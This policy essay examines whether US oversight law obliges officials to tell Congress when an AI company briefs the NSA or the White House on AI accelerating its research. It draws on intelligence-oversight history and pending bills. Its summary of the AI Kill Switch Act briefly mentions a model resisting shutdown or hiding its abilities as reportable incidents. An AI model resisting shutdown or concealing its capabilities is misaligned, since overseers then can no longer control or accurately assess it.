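After 2001 the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons and subjected some of them to waterboarding, which simulates drowning. It first briefed leaders of the intelligence committees in September 2002, after it had already waterboarded a prisoner. Officials later disagreed about whether the rules allowed such narrow briefings. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, had described the programme as covert action. According to Secrecy News' *Covert Action*, Dennis Blair, who became intelligence director in 2009, did not consider it covert action and thought the Gang of Eight limits should not have applied.

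Some of the few legislators who knew objected. In February 2003 Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote to the CIA urging it not to destroy its video recordings of interrogations. In 2005 Rockefeller twice asked for the agency's legal review of the recordings. The CIA refused to provide it, according to a statement by Rockefeller quoted in emptywheel's *Rockefeller to Politico Read the Damn SSCI Narrative Already* (2009). He also tried and failed to get his committee to investigate. The CIA destroyed the recordings that November. The full committees did not receive a complete briefing until Bush announced the programme in September 2006.

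The secrecy also made later oversight harder. In *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee*, Adler, Ekberg and colleagues (2014) wrote that the revelations about surveillance and detention deepened partisan tension on the committee and badly damaged members' trust in the agencies. Much of the review relies on the memories of Rockefeller and his staff, who had reasons to see events that way.

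The Senate committee opened an investigation in 2009, and this time its staff got the documents. They reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records and found that the agency had repeatedly misled Congress and the White House about how brutal the interrogations were and how well they worked. During the investigation, CIA officers searched computers that the Senate staff were using, and the agency's director later apologised. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of roughly 500 pages, but it kept the full report, of about 6,700 pages, classified.

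President Obama ended the CIA's interrogation programme by executive order in 2009, but a later president could have reversed that order. In 2015 Congress passed a law limiting CIA interrogators to the methods in the Army's public manual. The inquiry therefore came too late to restrain the officials who ran the programme, but it helped to restrain their successors.

### Phone records

Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, two Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had far better information about the NSA's collection of phone records than Rockefeller had about warrantless surveillance. From 2006, secret court orders let the agency collect Americans' call records in bulk, including the numbers and times but not the conversations. Both intelligence committees knew of the programme. Before Congress voted to renew the law in 2011, the administration prepared a classified paper about the programme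 for all members, but the House Intelligence Committee did not pass the paper on to the rest of the House.

Wyden and Udall thought the government was stretching the law but could not say publicly how. In May 2011 Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted it. Colleagues who had not read the classified paper could hardly tell what he meant, and Congress renewed the law. At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the intelligence director, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, or "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not correct it publicly without revealing the secret.

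Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the programme to journalists three months later, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The two senators could not build the majority they needed while most of the people they had to persuade did not know what the argument was about. A few senators who learned in confidence that AI research had sped up tenfold would be in much the same position.

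### Late and partisan briefings since 2025

The Gang of Eight's even party balance matters only if officials brief all of its members. When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the administration told Republican leaders in advance, while the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees learned of the strikes afterwards. The administration then postponed a briefing for all senators. After the press obtained an early assessment of the damage, the White House said it would share less classified information with Congress.

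In October 2025 officials briefed a group of Republican senators, and no Democrats, on military strikes against boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. Mark Warner protested, and about a week later officials briefed leaders of both parties.

Congress used a stronger tool to get video of the boat strikes. Its annual defence bill, passed in December 2025, withheld a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he gave the armed services committees the unedited recordings. That month, members of both committees saw footage of the most disputed strike. Hegseth was also under heavy pressure from the press, so they might have seen it even without the budget restriction.

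Section 702's expiry date gave Congress less leverage in 2026 than it might have expected, because surveillance under the law continued after it lapsed.

### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

British legislators have a permanent committee for secret matters, but the government has considerable control over it. The prime minister nominates the nine members of the Intelligence and Security Committee from both houses of Parliament, and Parliament then appoints them. They can read classified material and question the heads of the agencies, but ministers can withhold some sensitive information, and the prime minister can require the committee to remove material from its reports.

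These limits have affected its work. In 2018 it published critical findings on British involvement in the mistreatment of prisoners after 2001, but it had ended the inquiry early because the government would not let it question officers who had been involved. In October 2019 it sent a report on Russian interference to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. He did not clear it for publication before that December's election, and it did not come out until July 2020.

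In 2025 the committee warned that it had too few staff to keep doing its job, and objected that they worked for the Cabinet Office, whose intelligence work it oversees. It had also complained for several years that no prime minister had met it since 2014. Unlike American committees, it has no part in setting the agencies' budgets, so it applies pressure mainly by publishing critical reports, which the government must clear first.

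### What gave legislators influence

The American cases differ most in what legislators could examine and what they could refuse:

| Who knew | When they heard | What they could examine | What they used | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven leaders, Manhattan Project | Before a large request for money | An oral briefing | Their influence over colleagues, in the project's favour | More money, with few questions |
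| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Often before decisions | Secret data, with about 20 staff | Budgets, appointments, waiting periods | A larger programme |
| Leaders briefed on surveillance, 2001–2005 | After it began | Restricted briefings | A private letter | No known change |
| Leaders briefed on CIA detention, 2002–2006 | After the first waterboarding | Briefings, with key documents refused | Letters and requests | No known change |
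| Senate inquiry into detention, 2009–2014 | After the programme ended | Millions of pages, with its own staff | Publication and legislation | Limits on later interrogations |
| Wyden and Udall, phone records | While it was running | Classified papers, with committee staff | Vague public warnings | No change until the leak |

Staff and documents helped legislators most in finding out what was wrong, but they were not enough to stop it, as Wyden and Udall discovered. To stop it, legislators needed something the executive wanted, usually money or a confirmation vote, and enough colleagues to withhold it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had all of this and used it mainly to get more atomic energy, so even a well-equipped committee restrains a programme only if its members want to.

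Withholding money would be a weaker check on AI-driven acceleration than it was in most of these cases. Congress funded the bomb and the CIA's prisons, but AI companies pay for most of their own research. If a committee cut the NSA's budget for using a model, the company would still keep improving it. Legislators would therefore depend more on a legal right to demand documents from the company, and on learning of the acceleration early enough to pass a law.

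These cases probably make secret briefings look less effective than they are. A programme that officials drop after a private objection usually stays secret, and nobody has much reason to talk about it. One case became public only because somebody told Time magazine, which reported in 2004 that Nancy Pelosi, then the House Democratic leader, had objected strongly to a CIA plan to influence Iraq's coming election, and that the administration had scaled it back.

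Wyden and Udall had a similar success that they could not mention for two years. The NSA had also been collecting records of Americans' emails in bulk. After Snowden's leaks, the senators revealed that they had spent much of 2011 asking officials for evidence that this was useful, and that the agency had failed to produce any and shut the programme down that year. The NSA said it had stopped for operational and resource reasons. Both explanations could be true, since an agency that has to keep defending a programme of little value may well decide it is not worth the resources.

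## What wider disclosure would cost

Telling legislators or the public how much AI is speeding up a company's research could do harm. A rival could copy the company's methods only if the disclosure revealed them, but the size of the speedup alone might lead a rival to race, steal or attack. It might also lead investors to sell and voters to panic at home. Disclosing only that AI is speeding up AI research can do little further damage, because companies have already announced it.

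### What a rival could copy

Companies have good reason to guard their methods. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Someone who steals a better training technique, rather than a single finished model, can use it in every model they train afterwards. The technique may also fit into a few sentences. Experts at a RAND workshop said that even an idea as important as the one behind the transformer, the design underlying most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

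RAND's main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Briefing a congressional committee on training methods would work against this. But disclosing that research is running three times as fast as before would not reveal any techniques to a rival.

Some figures fall between these extremes. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measurements for companies to publish. Several, such as how often people check the AI's work or how far internal models are ahead of public ones, mainly show how far automation has gone. Others would be more useful to a competitor. If a company published how much each stage of training contributed to its progress, a rival would know where to use its own computing power.

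Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, called the commercial and geopolitical concerns "manageable". They thought leading American and Chinese companies probably already knew most of the industry-wide technical figures. For figures about a single company, they argued that the public interest outweighed the commercial cost, which is a value judgement and doesn't show that the cost is small. They made an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack, and they did not want a law to force companies to publish these measurements.

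Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that the government has a security interest both in protecting AI companies' trade secrets and in understanding what the companies are building. She said the two interests need not conflict. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published her testimony.

### What rivals can already find out

A foreign government can try to learn how fast a company's research is moving without a leak from Congress. In late September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in the room often covered the company's technical progress and its dealings with governments. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of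 planting bug in office* (2026) reported that prosecutors charged one of OpenAI's engineers and allege that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family. OpenAI thinks the device had been there for only about two days. But if the allegations are true, someone tried to record conversations in which executives might discuss the pace of research and what to tell the NSA.

In an earlier case, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI technology for China's benefit, according to an Axios story that Currier (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China*, reposted. AI companies are worried about spying. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reported that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI's hires rose from nine to 22. These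 figures don't measure whether the companies are stopping the spying.

Information can also leak through former employees. The experts RAND consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit them, and an engineer who joins a competitor will remember roughly how fast the old team was working, even without taking any documents. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about new abilities. Even so, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release.

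Competitors can learn a lot from a released model, though not the pace of research. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of sending millions of requests to American models and training their own models on the answers (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies said this greatly shortened the companies' development times. The technique works only on models that outsiders can use, so a company can protect its best model by keeping it internal. Keeping legislators uninformed adds nothing to that protection. Toner (2026) told senators in April that Chinese researchers were also innovative, and that it would be a mistake to attribute their progress to theft alone.

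Outsiders also can't easily work out the pace from test results. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, but Fist and colleagues noted that independent tests by Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. If specialists can't agree on whether progress has sped up, a rival can't tell from the same results how much it has. Computing purchases are also a poor guide. Satellite photos of a data centre can't show how much of it serves customers and how much runs automated research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that policymakers and the public know particularly little about systems that companies use only internally.

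A capable intelligence service can therefore probably get a rough figure from a spy, a recorder or a former employee, but legislators and voters can't. Keeping that figure secret hides it more reliably from them than from China. Publishing exact figures regularly would do more harm, because spies' information may be old or wrong, and a government deciding whether to spend billions on catching up would value official confirmation.

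### Who leaks

Opponents of wider briefings often say that politicians can't keep secrets. *Congress Is Crippling the CIA*, a magazine article from the 1980s, makes this argument about covert operations. At the time, 31 members of the two intelligence committees and more than 60 staff heard about proposed operations. Mike DeWine, then an Ohio congressman, said in the article that any of them could stop an operation by calling a reporter. The argument applies less well to AI research, because a company can continue its research after the pace becomes known. A legislator might still leak a figure to win support for a law that would slow the research.

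The most famous congressional leak is an ambiguous case. In 1975 a House committee under Otis Pike investigated the intelligence agencies at the same time as the Church Committee. It voted nine to four on 23 January 1976 to release its report, and that weekend someone gave copies to the New York Times and to Daniel Schorr of CBS, according to The New York Review of Books. The full House then voted against release. Schorr passed his copy to the Village Voice, a New York weekly, which published it in February. Time's *The Pike Papers* found little significant new information in the report.

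Nobody established who leaked the report. A House investigation was inconclusive, as Free Government Information notes. Pike feared that the CIA had leaked it to make his committee look bad, according to MuckRock's *Thanks to the CIA, you can read the report*. The leak hurt the committee badly by giving the agencies a chance to discredit it and block official publication. Members who want to keep receiving secrets have good reason to avoid another leak.

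In a later case, the Washington Post reported that President Reagan had approved covert action against Panama's leader, Manuel Noriega. A White House aide said this proved that you couldn't tell Congress anything. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee replied that reporters had called them about the plan before the committee's briefing. The newspaper's editors said they had sources in both branches, according to Time.

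Counts of leaks by source are scarce and poor. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) collects most of them. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers in the first half of 1986, and attributed 9 per cent of them, or about 13, to Congress. But the committee had an interest in the result, never published the study, and had to infer the sources of anonymous stories.

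A group responsible for a small share of leaks can still pose a large risk per person. If people in Congress made up less than 9 per cent of those who knew these secrets, as they very probably did, they leaked more per person than everyone else. The study therefore can't show whether briefing ten senators is riskier than briefing ten more officials.

In a Harvard survey from the same decade, 42 per cent of the current and former senior officials who replied admitted leaking to the press at least once. Only half of those who received the survey replied, and it did not record whether the leaked information was classified. Almost all the respondents had worked in the executive branch, so the result can't be used to compare it with Congress. Official figures are even less useful. *Data Security Chief Cites Six Leaks in Three Years*, a newspaper report from the 1980s, contrasted the government's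 formal count of six with a study that described leaks as a daily event.

Pozen also cited a study by the law professor Kathleen Clark, which found that Congress had leaked far less often than the executive, and that members were more likely to leak than their staff. The evidence is anecdotal, but it casts doubt on the usual way of limiting briefings, which is to brief the Gang of Eight without their staff. This excludes the people who are less likely to leak and more likely to understand the subject.

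Pozen mainly argues that the executive tolerates its own leaks because they are useful. Senior officials can test a policy in the press without admitting it is theirs, and some openness makes the public more willing to trust a secretive government. He found that the government had prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking to the media in the 96 years since Congress passed the main law against it.

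Some cases fit this account well. In the 1980s a naval analyst, Samuel Morison, got two years in prison for giving classified photographs to a magazine. Someone in the Reagan administration gave the Washington Post intelligence from NSA intercepts, but there is no evidence that the Justice Department looked for the source, according to The Intercept's *Reagan Administration Cavalierly Leaked NSA Signals Intelligence Apparently Without Informing the Agency* (2016). Dave Durenberger, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained in *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches* that a leak before a summit had helped one side of the administration's internal argument over arms control. He was defending his own institution, but his explanation is close to Pozen's.

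Sagar (2013), a political scientist, replied that Pozen underestimated how hard it is to stop leaks, given the limits of law and technology and the public's strong feelings about secrecy. On either view, a company that tells only the executive can't count on the information staying secret. In 2026, unnamed sources revealed more of the executive's secrets about AI than Senator Warner did.

If Pozen is right, telling only the executive also lets officials choose when to leak how fast AI research is moving, perhaps just before a vote on AI funding. The figure they leak could be misleading, and no legislator would know enough to correct it.

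### Alarm in the markets and among voters

A published figure could move share prices sharply, especially if it showed one company far ahead of the others. If the figure were shared in confidential briefings instead, anyone who heard it early could profit from it. A 2012 law forbids members of Congress and federal employees to trade on such information, but each additional person who knows makes the ban harder to enforce.

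Markets panicked after the encryption announcement in December 2026, partly because the government had explained so little. The episode therefore supports publishing a clear figure at least as strongly as it supports silence.

Fist and colleagues worried more about politics. They feared that if automated research caused visible harm, the public would demand quick action and Congress might pass a crude law, such as a broad ban on new data centres. But they concluded that the government should prepare early, and they generally preferred public disclosure. Voters who first learn about the speedup from a disaster may support the first bill proposed, because they haven't had the time to debate it that gradual disclosure would allow.

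Not every hostile reaction should count against disclosure, either. If people learn that research is moving five times faster and ask their representatives to slow it down, a company may lose money, but those people are using the information as citizens should.

### Whether openness could calm a race

Secrecy can make a race worse if each side thinks the other is further ahead than it is. Suppose Chinese officials believe that an American company's models have made its research ten times faster, when the true figure is two. They might approve a rushed programme or an attempt to steal the company's best model. Publishing the true figure could calm them and make either decision less likely.

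This would work only if their fears were exaggerated. If they believed the figure was two and it was really ten, the same announcement would alarm them. A rival might cut its safety testing if it learned it was only slightly behind, or sabotage the leader's data centres if it learned it could never catch up.

The rival would also have to believe what it read. A company might understate its progress to look harmless or exaggerate it to raise money. Fist and colleagues proposed that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare ways for each side to verify what the other is doing. Without such verification, Beijing would probably have little confidence in a reassuring figure from an American company.

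Even believable evidence that a rival is behind may not stop a race. In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown American officials that the Soviets had very few, and the officials had good reason to trust their own satellites. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the armed forces and their supporters in Congress wanted them. AI companies would also have reasons at home to keep racing, since they compete with each other for customers and investors.

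The case for publishing is therefore strongest while the speedup is modest. A low figure gives rivals little reason to panic and may correct some of their fears, but a very high one could provoke them just when legislators most need to know it. A company that published low figures and then stopped would also reveal the secret, because everyone would guess that the number had risen. Publishing only a rough range would reduce this problem, since the company could keep reporting "more than five times" whether the true figure was six or sixty. Legislators would still need the exact figure in confidence, because a sixfold speedup and a sixtyfold one would require very different laws.

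## Whether US law already requires Congress to be told

Congress would not need a new law if existing statutes already required officials to tell it what they learn about AI speeding up AI research. Several statutes require the executive to tell congressional committees about secret activities, but Congress wrote them with spying, weapons programmes and military operations in mind. To test whether they would apply here, suppose a company tells the NSA and some White House staff that its models have tripled the speed of its research, but doesn't give them a model to use.

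Similar conversations may already be happening. In August 2026 an NSA official said there were "a lot of conversations" in industry, especially with the companies that build the most advanced models. He did not name the companies or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased system (Defense One, 2026).

No court appears to have decided a case like this one. Agencies and committees usually resolve disputes about notification between themselves, so any answer rests on legal analysis rather than settled case law.

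### The main statutes

Section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *General congressional oversight provisions* (2015), makes the president responsible for keeping the intelligence committees informed. Section 3092, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, puts a similar duty on the director of national intelligence and the heads of agencies involved in intelligence. Section 3093 covers covert action. Title 10, on the armed forces, has separate rules for military cyber operations and for special access programmes, which are secret projects with tighter limits on who may know than ordinary classified work.

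| Law | What starts the duty | Who must be told | How fast | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 3091 and 3092 | "Intelligence activities", including significant planned ones | Both intelligence committees | "Fully and currently", with no set number of days | "Due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters" |
| 50 U.S.C. 3093 | The president's approval of a covert action | Both intelligence committees | "As soon as possible" and before the action starts | The president can tell only the Gang of Eight, or delay notice and explain why |
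| 10 U.S.C. 119 | A plan to start a Pentagon special access programme | The armed services and appropriations committees | 30 days before it starts | The defence secretary can give some details only to committee leaders |
| 10 U.S.C. 395 | A "sensitive military cyber operation" | The armed services and appropriations committees | Within 48 hours afterwards | Covert actions, and training exercises to which the affected countries consent |

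The company's briefing is neither a covert action nor a military cyber operation. Section 119 of the U.S. Code applies only to a programme, and an official does not start a programme by taking notes at a meeting.

But the NSA might have to notify Congress, depending on how it stores those notes. Intelligence agencies have their own version of special access programmes, called controlled access programs, which they divide into compartments open only to approved people. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, an agency head cannot create a new compartment before notifying the intelligence committees, the appropriations committees and the party leaders in both chambers. The director of national intelligence must brief them on each programme at least twice a year. The NSA would therefore have to notify Congress before creating a compartment for the company's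 figures, but not if it used an existing compartment or ordinary classification.

### Whether listening is an intelligence activity

If no new compartment is created, whether the law requires telling Congress depends on what counts as an intelligence activity. Section 3091 doesn't fully define the term, and specifies only that it includes covert actions and financial intelligence activities. According to the U.S. Code's history of the section, Congress last amended it in 2010, long before AI systems could do much AI research.

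The argument for a duty to report is that the law is broad, since Section 3092 covers "all intelligence activities" that an agency engages in. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, uses that term for everything it authorises the intelligence agencies to do, though its definition doesn't determine what the statute means. The NSA would also be learning something valuable to national security from a source who would not tell the public. If it learned the same fact about a Chinese company by intercepting emails, most people would call that intelligence.

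It can also be argued that Congress need not be told, because the agency has only listened. The company is doing the faster research, and not on the government's behalf. Agencies talk to technology companies all the time, and the committees would get too many notices if every sales pitch counted. The information also concerns an American company, not a foreign power. That last point would be stronger under a bill the Senate Intelligence Committee approved in 2026. The bill would limit the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

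The argument against a duty to tell Congress is slightly stronger for a single briefing that the NSA did not request. That argument weakens once the agency acts on the information. If the NSA asks for monthly figures, or has analysts work out what they mean for competition with China, it is collecting and analysing information for national security purposes, which is ordinary intelligence work.

Even then, the NSA might not have to write to the committees. The statute requires a written report only for a significant planned activity or a significant failure. Under ODNI's *Congressional Notification*, a 2017 directive on how to apply the law, the head of each agency decides what to report. One test is whether an activity will probably have a major impact on important national security interests. A meeting about research that has tripled in speed might not have such an impact, even if the research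 itself might.

Another part of the directive fits the case better. As a matter of policy, agencies should report developments that affect their programmes and will probably concern Congress because of their substantial impact on national security. This would seem to apply if the NSA changed its plans for codebreaking or cyber defence because of what the company told it. In unclear cases, the directive favours notification. An internal NSA note from 2004, published in The Intercept's *Keeping Congress Informed* (2018), also treated a major impact on national security as a possible reason to notify Congress. A cautious NSA director would therefore probably tell the committees, but one who preferred silence could defend it.

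The deadline is also weak. An agency normally has 14 days to send its notice, but the 14 days begin only when the agency head makes a final decision that the matter is reportable, and there is no deadline for that decision.

A director could also cite the "due regard" exception to limit what the committees hear. But under Section 3091, an agency can't withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would itself be an unauthorised disclosure. Agencies sometimes brief only the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) notes that no statute provides for these "Gang of Four" briefings, but the committees have reportedly accepted them. General Rudd's conversations with Senators Warner and Cotton about Mythos resembled these briefings.

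If an intelligence committee already suspects something, it can ask for information about intelligence activities, including their legal basis, and section 3092 requires agencies to provide it. Section 3091 also directs each intelligence committee to alert its chamber, or another committee, to intelligence matters that need attention. The commerce committees might hear about the company's research this way, but only after someone on an intelligence committee knew enough to ask.

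### If the government starts using the model

If the company gives the NSA its model and analysts use it to sort intercepted messages, that is an intelligence activity on any reading of the law, so the NSA must keep the committees informed. This is the first point at which the agency clearly has that duty, unless it had already created a compartment or begun analysing the company's figures.

However, the duty covers the NSA's use of the model, not the company's research. The agency could report that a new AI system was sorting messages without mentioning how quickly the company was building the next one. A committee could then ask for everything the NSA held on the model, and those papers might include that information.

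If the company briefed the NSA in January and supplied the model in June, the committees might hear nothing for five months. If it were doing research at three times its former pace, it would have done 15 months' worth by then.

Suppose the military's Cyber Command uses the model to disable a foreign government's servers. The defence secretary must notify the armed services and appropriations committees within 48 hours, but only if the operation counts as sensitive. Under the U.S. Code, this generally means that the United States is not openly fighting the target, and that officials see at least a medium risk of consequences such as retaliation, unwanted detection or damage to other systems. The secretary can also treat other operations as sensitive. The law doesn't require the notice to include which AI model the operators used.

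Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 would not change the oversight of some cyber operations, particularly those that prepare the way for conventional attacks. Congress rewrote the definition in 2021, so part of this argument may be out of date. The same committees also receive quarterly briefings on military activities in cyberspace, including clandestine ones, under another section of the U.S. Code.

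If the NSA broke into the same servers to copy files, it would be gathering intelligence, and the intelligence committees would be the ones told. Since Rudd heads both agencies, his choice of which one acts could determine which legislators find out.

The strictest rules apply if the president approves using the model in a covert action, such as secretly spreading persuasive messages before a foreign election. He must approve the action in a document called a finding, which the intelligence committees must normally receive before the action starts. If he shows it only to the Gang of Eight, he has 180 days to give all committee members access or explain why he won't. The finding must disclose whether any outside party other than a government contractor will play a significant part, so it might not mention an AI company that worked under contract.

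### Officials outside the intelligence agencies

In the original case, White House staff heard the briefing along with the NSA. If the company had told only the White House staff, sections 3091 and 3092 would probably not have applied, because an adviser who hears about a company's research is not carrying out an intelligence activity. The same is true of most Treasury and Commerce Department officials, although the Treasury has an intelligence office that falls under the same rules as the NSA. Executive Order 14409 gives both departments and several White House officials a role in the testing scheme, so a company could easily tell someone who has no duty to inform the intelligence committees.

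Congress has partly closed this gap for secret programmes. Section 3348 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires departments such as Commerce to notify party leaders and the relevant committees 30 days before starting a special access programme. In 2022 Congress added a rule for similar programmes "established anywhere in the Federal Government", including those set up at the president's direction. That rule requires notice only to the four party leaders, and the office in charge can't spend money on the programme until it has briefed them. But White House staff could discuss the company's figures for months without setting up anything that counts as a programme.

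Two laws from 2017 require the executive branch to tell Congress about some intelligence policies and agreements. *Congressional oversight of policy directives and guidance*, a section of the U.S. Code, gives the director of national intelligence 15 days to notify the intelligence committees when the president issues a policy document that assigns tasks to the intelligence agencies. This includes classified annexes, so the committees should have received a summary of any annex to NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security. The next section of the code requires intelligence agencies to send Congress, within 60 days, any significant agreement they make with other parts of the government. It does not mention agreements with companies, so it would not require the NSA to send Congress a copy of an agreement to receive a company's figures every month.

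Officials may also act on what they learn, for example by restricting a model. In August 2026, a group of senators wrote that it was "essential" for the executive to keep Congress "fully apprised" when it used delegated powers such as export controls (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). They asked what legal authority the administration was relying on to restrict AI models, which suggests they had not received a satisfactory answer.

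### No duty on the company

All these statutes bind officials, and none requires the company to tell Congress anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes newer AI provisions, but these do not require it either. They mostly concern how agencies buy, test and secure AI systems. A committee aide told Axios that the classified briefings OpenAI and Anthropic gave House staff in April were "proactive engagement", which is consistent with the briefings being voluntary.

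A company that wants to tell Congress has some legal protection. If it signs a secrecy agreement connected with an intelligence activity, section 3347 requires the agreement to state that it does not bar disclosures to Congress. This may not reassure a company that fears losing a government contract.

Officials might refuse to pass on the figure because it is a trade secret. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for government employees to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority, and the June order promised confidentiality to companies that submit their models. These give officials a convenient reason not to volunteer the figure, but neither is a strong reason to refuse a committee that asks for it. The Freedom of Information Act states that it does not authorize withholding information from Congress, and in the 1970s federal courts let the Federal Trade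 Commission give companies' trade secrets to committees that had asked for them.

### Why freedom-of-information requests would probably fail

The public has much weaker rights than a committee. The Freedom of Information Act covers records that federal agencies hold, so it does not cover the company's files, and a spoken briefing may leave no record. The act also excludes the president's closest advisers, though some White House offices, including that of the National Cyber Director, answer requests. The NSA can withhold classified information and, under a separate law, information about its activities. It can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records.

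Even if nobody had classified the figure, the exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information would probably cover it. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A company that gave the NSA its figures privately, under a promise of secrecy, could easily meet that test. The test would be harder to meet if the company had already published similar figures, which gives companies a small extra reason not to publish them.

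## How a law on notifying Congress could be written

Existing law does not clearly require the NSA to tell Congress if it learns that a company's research has tripled in speed. Members of both parties introduced bills in 2025 and 2026 that would give legislators new reports about AI. None of the four main bills contains a public provision requiring anyone to tell Congress when a company briefs an agency on how AI is speeding up its research.

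### What the pending bills would send to Congress

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its annual bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026), by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May. Under Section 701, the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would run a three-year pilot programme to warn AI companies about foreign spying, theft and sabotage. Companies could send information back, and the government would have to withhold it from the public.

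NSA and company staff might talk often under this programme, and the pace of research could easily come up. But the NSA would have to send the intelligence committees only one report, at least 90 days before the pilot ends, on how well the sharing had worked. It would not have to tell the committees what the companies had said about their own research.

Section 705 would produce more frequent reports. Every 180 days, the director of national intelligence would send the committees a classified list of new uses of AI that any intelligence agency was considering for the following year, with the risks, tests and expected costs. The provision came from Senator Mark Kelly, according to *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* (Senator Mark Kelly's office). The list would help a committee find out if the NSA planned to use a company's internal model, but it would not cover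 a briefing that led to no planned use. A much stronger version of a model already on the agency's list might also not count as new.

The bill mentions faster AI development, but only abroad. Under section 708, a government research agency would study the dangers that "accelerated development" of AI by foreign nations poses to American intelligence systems, then brief the committees.

The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill, H.R. 9624, on 20 July, according to BillTrack50's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The committee's summary lists more money for advanced models, a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and stronger requirements to share information on "AI threats and safety". That phrase is broad, but the summary does not mention the pace of companies' research. Both bills also have classified parts, which could contain other instructions.

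Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and there was no public sign by then of a final text that included the AI provisions. Congress tends to fold the intelligence bill into the annual defence bill, which often reaches the president at the end of the year, according to CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

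Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) comes closest to requiring that Congress be told about acceleration. The Energy Department would test advanced AI systems, and developers would have to supply code, training data and model weights on request. The department would send Congress a plan for regulation within 360 days and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to summarise the test results on several dangers, including "automated AI development capabilities".

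Congress would therefore learn whether models could do AI research in a test, but not necessarily how much research they were doing at a company, or that the company had told the NSA about it. Hawley's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 and does not appear to have become law.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House, 2026) has a narrower purpose. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Companies would have to be able to shut down their models and report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities or unintentionally causing at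 least ten deaths, but not AI speeding up AI research.

Congress would receive a report only after the department had ordered a company to act, and the bill sets no deadline for that report and names no committee to receive it. The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and make it available to others, so it would not cover a company that kept its only powerful model to itself. This bill, too, does not appear to have become law.

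### What should start the duty

A law could require a company to notify Congress once AI had made its research, say, twice as fast. This speedup is what Congress most needs to know about, but it is hard to define. Suppose a project spends half its time on writing code and half on running experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster but does not speed up the experiments, the project takes 55 per cent of its former time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. The company could truthfully call this a tenfold speedup in coding or a 1.8-fold speedup in research, and it would not have to notify Congress because research had not become twice as fast. If the company also doubled its computing power that year, nobody could say exactly how much of the gain came from AI.

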